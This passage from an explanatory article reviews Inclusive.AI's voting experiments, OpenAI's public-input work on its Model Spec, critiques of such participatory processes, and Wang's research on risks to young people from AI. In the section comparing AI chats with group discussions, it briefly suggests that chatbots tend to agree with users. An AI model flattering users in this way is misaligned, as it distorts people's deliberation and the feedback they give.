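The second experiment used political video instead of images. Sharma and colleagues first interviewed ten US journalists and media specialists, whom they found through personal connections. Each interpreted a video of a presidential debate and then commented on ChatGPT's account of it.

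The journalists thought the AI summary was factually accurate but missed the drama of the conflict, the personal attacks and the candidates' failure to back up their statements. They also wanted more background and better storytelling. One said she would ask for the "back-and-forth banter" between the moderator and Donald Trump. Another would not use ChatGPT for a single video but might use it to count interruptions across a hundred videos.

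The team then recruited 114 US internet users through CloudResearch, a service that finds people for online studies, and paid them $30 each. All of them already used generative AI and none was over 54, so they were not a cross-section of the public. They discussed GPT-4's interpretation of the 2020 debate clip and had 48 hours to vote. The voting setups were the same as before, but the options were new because pilot studies had led the team to replace vague ones, such as "Advanced Modality Integration Technique", with plainer choices.

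| Setup | People | Keep current model | Provide more specific facts | Add a user feedback loop | Analyze emotions and sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, equal | 29 | 8% | 43% | 15% | 26% |
| Quadratic, 20/80 | 30 | 12% | 33% | 22% | 31% |
| Weighted, equal | 27 | 12% | 39% | 19% | 29% |
| Weighted, 20/80 | 28 | 14% | 40% | 19% | 24% |

The options rank in the same order in all four setups: facts, emotions, feedback, no change. This is hard to reconcile with the abstract, where Sharma and colleagues write that voting methods "significantly influence outcomes." They report no test of whether the method changed how people divided their tokens. In the results, they describe support for facts and emotional analysis as stable across both methods, which fits the table better.

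The team also argues that early adopters with 80% of the power narrowed the gap between emotional analysis and the feedback loop. The gap is smaller in the 20/80 setups, but the table averages each person's percentages without weighting them by tokens held, so it can't show that the large holders swayed the result.

According to the abstract, experts emphasized emotion and narrative, while the public prioritized factual clarity, objectivity and emotional neutrality. The public did want facts, and one participant suggested marking false statements in red and true ones in green. But participants also complained that the AI had missed a heated argument, and emotional analysis was their second choice in every setup. The journalists also checked facts against several sources in their own work. The difference between the groups is probably smaller than the abstract suggests, but they can't be compared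 directly because the journalists never voted on the four options.

The evidence for voting differences between political parties is also weak. Republicans appeared less likely than Democrats to vote for more facts (p = 0.084) and more likely to vote for a feedback loop (p = 0.054). Neither p-value is below 0.05, and only about 25 participants were Republicans. There was stronger evidence that Republicans felt more able to help shape AI through the process, by about half a point out of five (p = 0.007).

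Participants in all four setups were fairly satisfied. The average rating of the voting process was highest for quadratic voting with 20/80 power, at 4.17 out of 5, and lowest for quadratic voting with equal power, at 3.89. The team had singled out that last combination as the best in the first experiment. One participant liked "the square thing" because it limited the influence of people with more tokens.

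Sharma and colleagues conclude that quadratic voting and equal power both made people less worried about unexpected outcomes. Whether that is right depends on how one statement was worded. In a figure, the statement is that the distribution of power "would not" lead to unexpected outcomes, so the positive effects (0.48 points for quadratic voting and 0.40 for equal power) mean less worry. In the questionnaire, the statement is that it "can," so the same effects would mean more worry unless the team reversed the scores.

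The two experiments also seem to conflict on liberal democracy. Quadratic voting slightly lowered the liberal democracy rating in the first, but according to the abstract of the second, it strengthened perceptions of both liberal democracy and political equality. If the effect did reverse, the different participants and topics could explain it. But the second paper gives no figure for the effect on liberal democracy, and its figure for political equality (0.81 points, p below 0.001) is for equal power rather than quadratic voting. The better-supported finding is that, as expected, people felt more politically equal when they had the same number of tokens.

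People also behaved differently with an AI than with each other. In the first experiment, they expressed scattered opinions to the AI, while group discussions had more considered replies and more disagreement. In the second, they tended to start positively with the AI and then make suggestions, while groups began with concerns and debate. The team suggests that the AI chats may have had less conflict because the AI tends to agree with users. Another explanation is that the AI chat came first, so people had already worked out their opinions before joining a group.

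### Untested claims about minorities and centralized decisions

According to both papers, quadratic voting gave marginalized people significantly more influence than one person, one vote would have, but neither experiment had a group that used one person, one vote. Everyone in the first experiment also belonged to an underserved group, so there was no majority of other users for them to influence or outvote. In a proper test, researchers would include both underserved and other users, ask the minority beforehand what it wanted, and measure how often it got its way under each voting rule. The team could make a rough start with its existing data by counting each person's favorite option as a single vote, although people might choose differently if they had only one.

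The team also concludes that the process can leave people more satisfied than decisions made by a few AI companies. Again, there was no comparison group, such as people who learned that a company had made the decision for them. The paid volunteers' high ratings show that they liked taking part, but not that they would have been less satisfied with a company's decision.

How much deliberation contributed is uncertain because neither experiment had a group that voted without discussion. Some participants said that discussion helped them refine their preferences, but many said in exit interviews that they ultimately voted according to their own preferences.

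Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the first experiment was limited to one kind of AI model and to group discussions with fixed instructions. They warn that misleading statements could distort the vote in a public version, and that quadratic voting could give small groups too much influence for their size. They suggest testing whether groups with a different mix of people would reach the same decisions.

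They plan to compare the platform with top-down moderation, crowd voting without deliberation, and expert-only audits. They would measure trust, transparency and how well each approach corrects errors in AI output. The last measure would test whether the process improves the AI, while the first two experiments mainly measured what people wanted and how they felt about voting.

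## What OpenAI did with public input, and what Wang did next

In January 2024, OpenAI described what it had learned from its ten grant teams and what it planned to do next (*Democratic inputs to AI grant program*, 2024). Many teams found that people's views changed often, sometimes from day to day. A single vote may record a passing opinion. Majority voting could also leave a small group with strong views very unhappy. In every session, the Collective Dialogues team met a few people who thought it was wrong to stop an AI assistant from answering certain questions, whatever the reason, and the majority outvoted them. But the same team produced guidelines, including some on vaccine information, that more than 72% of Democrats, independents and Republicans supported.

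OpenAI credited Inclusive.AI with recording how strongly people felt, since participants could divide their tokens among several statements. It also wrote that the team had found people see a voting method as fairer and more democratic if it shows how strongly they feel and gives everyone an equal say. The experiments support the claim about an equal say better, because both voting methods let people show how strongly they felt and the team didn't test one that lacked this feature.

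OpenAI promised to set up a "Collective Alignment" team of researchers and engineers, who would build a system for collecting public input and feeding it into OpenAI's models, and run pilots with the grant teams' prototypes. The company kept working with some of the grantees. Moats and Ganguly, in *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?*, name members of two teams, Collective Dialogues and Case Law, which had asked people to judge specific cases instead of general principles. They spoke or wrote to six of the ten teams, but not to Inclusive.AI. Most were happy with the program and said OpenAI had not tried to steer them. Many also had the impression that the company was not very interested in their results, and some suspected that it already had a plan.

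### Public input to the Model Spec

The Collective Alignment work focused on the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Pilot studies with about 1,000 people informed some of its February 2025 changes, according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). In August, OpenAI reported on a more elaborate exercise in *Collective alignment* (2025).

That exercise had about 1,000 participants in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which reasonable people might disagree about the best answer. For each prompt, they ranked four possible answers, explained their choice and scored statements about what a good answer should do. OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, which the participants did not read, and then compared the two rankings.

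People agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. If OpenAI counted pairs of answers, as its list of limitations suggests, random guessing would have scored 50%. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had already been trained on human preference data, which probably affected how it interpreted the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training instead of the text, so the 80% figure is not a clean measure of support for the rules. Disagreement was concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

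OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, an AI model looked for patterns, drafted new wording and tested whether it brought the rankings closer together. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote the proposals. The researcher found that participants wanted the AI to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated approach missed. Staff then decided which proposals to adopt. Nobody asked the participants whether the final wording was what they meant.

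One change OpenAI adopted clarified that its models may write political content "crafted for an unspecified or broad audience," whatever the topic, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a summary by a company that sells access to AI models. Participants also favored allowing more personalized political content, which OpenAI rejected because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale, and erotica for consenting adults, which it postponed.

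OpenAI released the revised Spec on September 12, 2025, and in its *Model Release Notes* credited the Collective Alignment process with several improvements. This is good evidence that public input changed the written rules, but weaker evidence that it changed a model, because OpenAI writes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that the Spec is usually up to three months ahead of its models' behavior and that training may lag behind the text.

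None of this links an Inclusive.AI vote to a change in a model, or even in the Spec. The August 2025 account does not mention the project or any other grant team. The program may have had an indirect influence, since Tyna Eloundou, who co-wrote OpenAI's 2024 account of it, was also a core contributor to the 2025 exercise. But the 2025 exercise did not use Inclusive.AI's main features. Participants ranked answers without group discussion and had no tokens to divide. OpenAI also recruited a broad pool of people rather than concentrating on underserved groups.

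OpenAI returned to the same participants' answers in January 2026, when *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) released a dataset of 986 prompts with about 15,000 criteria for a good answer. Participants had written some of the criteria themselves and rated each one they saw from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). To score an answer, the researchers add up the criteria it meets, weighting each by its average rating times the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. This means a criterion that 16 people rated counts twice as much as one with the same average that only one person rated.

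Like Inclusive.AI's tokens, these ratings record how strongly people feel. But the total isn't limited, so someone can give every criterion a 10, while a person with 100 tokens has to choose where to use them.

For a shorter version of the dataset, the researchers kept up to four highly rated criteria per prompt that did not conflict with one another. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full list includes one participant's request for relevant Islamic context and a criterion to avoid moral or religious commentary unless the user asks for it. The short list includes neither. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short version often reflects the dominant views among participants, which is a particular problem for anyone trying to represent small groups.

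They then tested the scores with 982 people, 685 of whom had taken part before. When the scores favored one of two answers, the average participant agreed a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the combined ranking of all participants on about 75% of pairs. The scores therefore predict a group's preferences better than one person's. Hitzig and colleagues present the dataset as a tool for studying disagreement and diagnosing model behavior, and do not claim that it represents what everyone wants from AI.

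In March 2026 OpenAI said it was still investing in collective alignment. It did not mention public input from that process in its release notes for the Model Spec updates of October 2025, December 2025 and August 2026.

### Should participation be smaller and more local?

Moats and Ganguly object that OpenAI was looking for a single process that would work for everyone. OpenAI's call for proposals favored online methods and asked for experiments with at least 500 people. The highest published count for Inclusive.AI's first experiment is 235 people.

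They think large exercises of this kind tend to produce principles too general to give an AI much guidance. Their example is "The wisdom of elders is important," which Republicans and Democrats might both accept without agreeing on what a chatbot should do about it. They would rather start with a particular community and a practical task, and ask people about their problems before asking for rules.

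Moats and Ganguly tried this with a few teachers in Kolkata, India, who used ChatGPT to write quiz questions. They expected the teachers to object to Western examples, such as a grammar question about a quick brown fox. The teachers did not mind, but one worried that if teachers across the country used ChatGPT, students might learn to predict the questions. Unlike Inclusive.AI's voters, who had to choose from four options set by that project's researchers, the teachers could bring up a problem that nobody had planned for.

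The exercise was informal, and the researchers found the teachers through their own contacts, so it illustrates the argument more than it tests it. The strongest objection to the argument is that millions of people use the same general-purpose models, and a local meeting cannot settle how those models behave for everyone else. Blind people who relied on Be My AI, for example, were a specific community with a specific problem, but the solution depended on companies elsewhere. Local groups could still identify problems for a larger process to deal with. Moats and Ganguly allow for this, since they reject the idea that designers have to choose between paying close attention to people's needs and involving large numbers of people.

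They also credit Inclusive.AI with recruiting people whom a representative sample might overlook. That risk is a good reason for a separate process, but its results cannot represent the views of the whole public.

### Who sets the questions and who makes the decision?

A more basic objection is that the companies stay in charge. In a talk summarized in *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance*, Claudia Chwalisz of the research organization DemocracyNext argued that AI companies choose the questions, often leave out important ones, and are free to ignore the answers. She asked whether a process commissioned by the organization it is supposed to govern can ever provide real democratic oversight. Moats and Ganguly quote Marci Harris of the civic technology organization POPVOX, who called exercises with nothing at stake "market research."

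The August 2025 exercise fits this description fairly well. OpenAI chose the prompts, wrote or generated the answers and decided which changes to make. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) includes the principle that humanity should control how AI is used and how its behavior is shaped, but OpenAI staff approve changes to the document.

A thousand people who read English and worked through one prompt at a time were not in a good position to consider a rule's wider effects. Someone might like a political message tailored to their own views without thinking about what happens when a campaign sends millions of such messages. OpenAI reasonably makes this point in its list of limitations and says that more consequential changes need more deliberation and expert advice. It would be hard to justify binding a company to the results of an early experiment with an unrepresentative sample.

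But this is a reason to improve the process, and it does not justify always giving the company the last word. OpenAI could, for example, choose a narrow question where no answer would be dangerous, give people time to hear from experts, and agree in advance to follow the result. It did publish some proposals it had rejected, with its reasons, so outsiders can at least challenge them. Chwalisz also regards the companies' experiments as useful building blocks.

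*Toward Democracy Levels for AI* (2024), by Aviv Ovadya and colleagues, grades a participatory process by how much authority an organization hands over to it. Near the bottom of the scale, the public informs a decision that the organization still makes alone. Higher up, the public's decision is binding, and higher still, the public also has a say in which questions come up and how the process works.

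By this standard, Inclusive.AI's voters were near the bottom, since their vote did not bind OpenAI. People in the August 2025 exercise had slightly more influence because OpenAI had set up an internal review to consider changes based on their answers. Quadratic voting and equal tokens only divide power among the voters, so they do not affect this assessment.

Sharma and colleagues report that 81% of participants in the first Inclusive.AI experiment nevertheless agreed or strongly agreed that their contributions would be used appropriately to design the AI model. Only about 2% disagreed, and the average rating was 6.14 out of 7. The participant who doubted that developers would follow the vote was therefore in a small minority, but had the more realistic view of what the vote could do.

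The team has also proposed a "Challenge this Response" button for disputing an AI's output. It would partly address the objection about who sets the questions, because users could raise problems as they ran into them. A blind person could have complained as soon as Be My AI stopped describing people in photos, without waiting for a researcher to choose the topic. But a company would have to add the button, decide how many complaints justify a vote and then act on the result. Unless the company committed to responding, the button would differ little from OpenAI's existing feedback forms.

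### Who is missing from online participation?

Even a binding vote would not be very democratic if large groups could not take part. OpenAI reported that most of the ten teams had serious difficulty recruiting people with limited access to digital technology. Some teams found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that optimists tended to be more enthusiastic about how AI models behave. Online samples may therefore make the public look more satisfied with that behavior than it is.

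Even when people join a discussion, a process that depends on automatic transcripts can lose what they say. The Philippine news organization Rappler held focus groups online and in person, but the speech recognition software its team used had trouble with Tagalog and other Filipino languages.

Inclusive.AI reached blind people and people from several Global South countries, which many online studies do not. But many of these participants were already frequent users of AI. Someone in Bangladesh who uses ChatGPT every day may have more in common with an AI user in the United States than with a neighbor who has no internet connection. The August 2025 exercise let people explain their choices in their native language, but they still had to read English.

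The best argument for using these samples is that company staff, who would usually decide instead, are even less representative. That is a fair reason to listen to the participants, but not to treat their answers as the views of the people who are missing. In-person meetings, human interpreters and recruitment through local organizations would help include them, but would cost more per person.

### Wang's research on young people and AI

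Wang has also studied the risks young people face when they use AI. In *Understanding Generative AI Risks for Youth* (2025), Yaman Yu, Wang and colleagues analyzed 344 chat transcripts between young people and chatbots, 30,305 Reddit discussions and 153 reported incidents. They identified 84 risks and sorted them into six groups, which cover harms to mental well-being and social development as well as more familiar problems such as privacy and exploitation.

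These sources can show what kinds of harm occur, but not how common they are. People are more likely to post about a conversation that upset them than about one that helped with their homework, and incident reports leave out ordinary use.

The group then turned to detecting the risks. For *YouthSafe* (2025), Yu, Wang and colleagues built a benchmark of 12,449 labeled conversation excerpts covering 78 types of risk, including grooming and emotional overreliance. Widely used moderation models missed many of the risks, especially when the harm depended on context. The team's model, also called YouthSafe, did substantially better, but as with UniPass, the group was testing its own system, this time on its own benchmark.

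For *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, the researchers interviewed 26 parents and experts in child development about AI companions, chatbots that act as a friend or partner, and showed them excerpts from real conversations. Parents tended to see a single mention of suicide or a flirtatious remark as a serious risk, while experts looked for patterns over time, such as growing dependence on the chatbot. Parents also wanted more oversight, whereas experts preferred to alert adults only in a crisis.

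In all three projects, the people affected supplied evidence but did not make decisions. Much of the material came from young people's conversations, and in the companion study adults judged what was safe for young people. Researchers have good reasons to be careful about asking minors to discuss self-harm or sexual content. But how much a parent should be able to see also affects a teenager's privacy, and teenagers might well disagree with both the parents and the experts about it.
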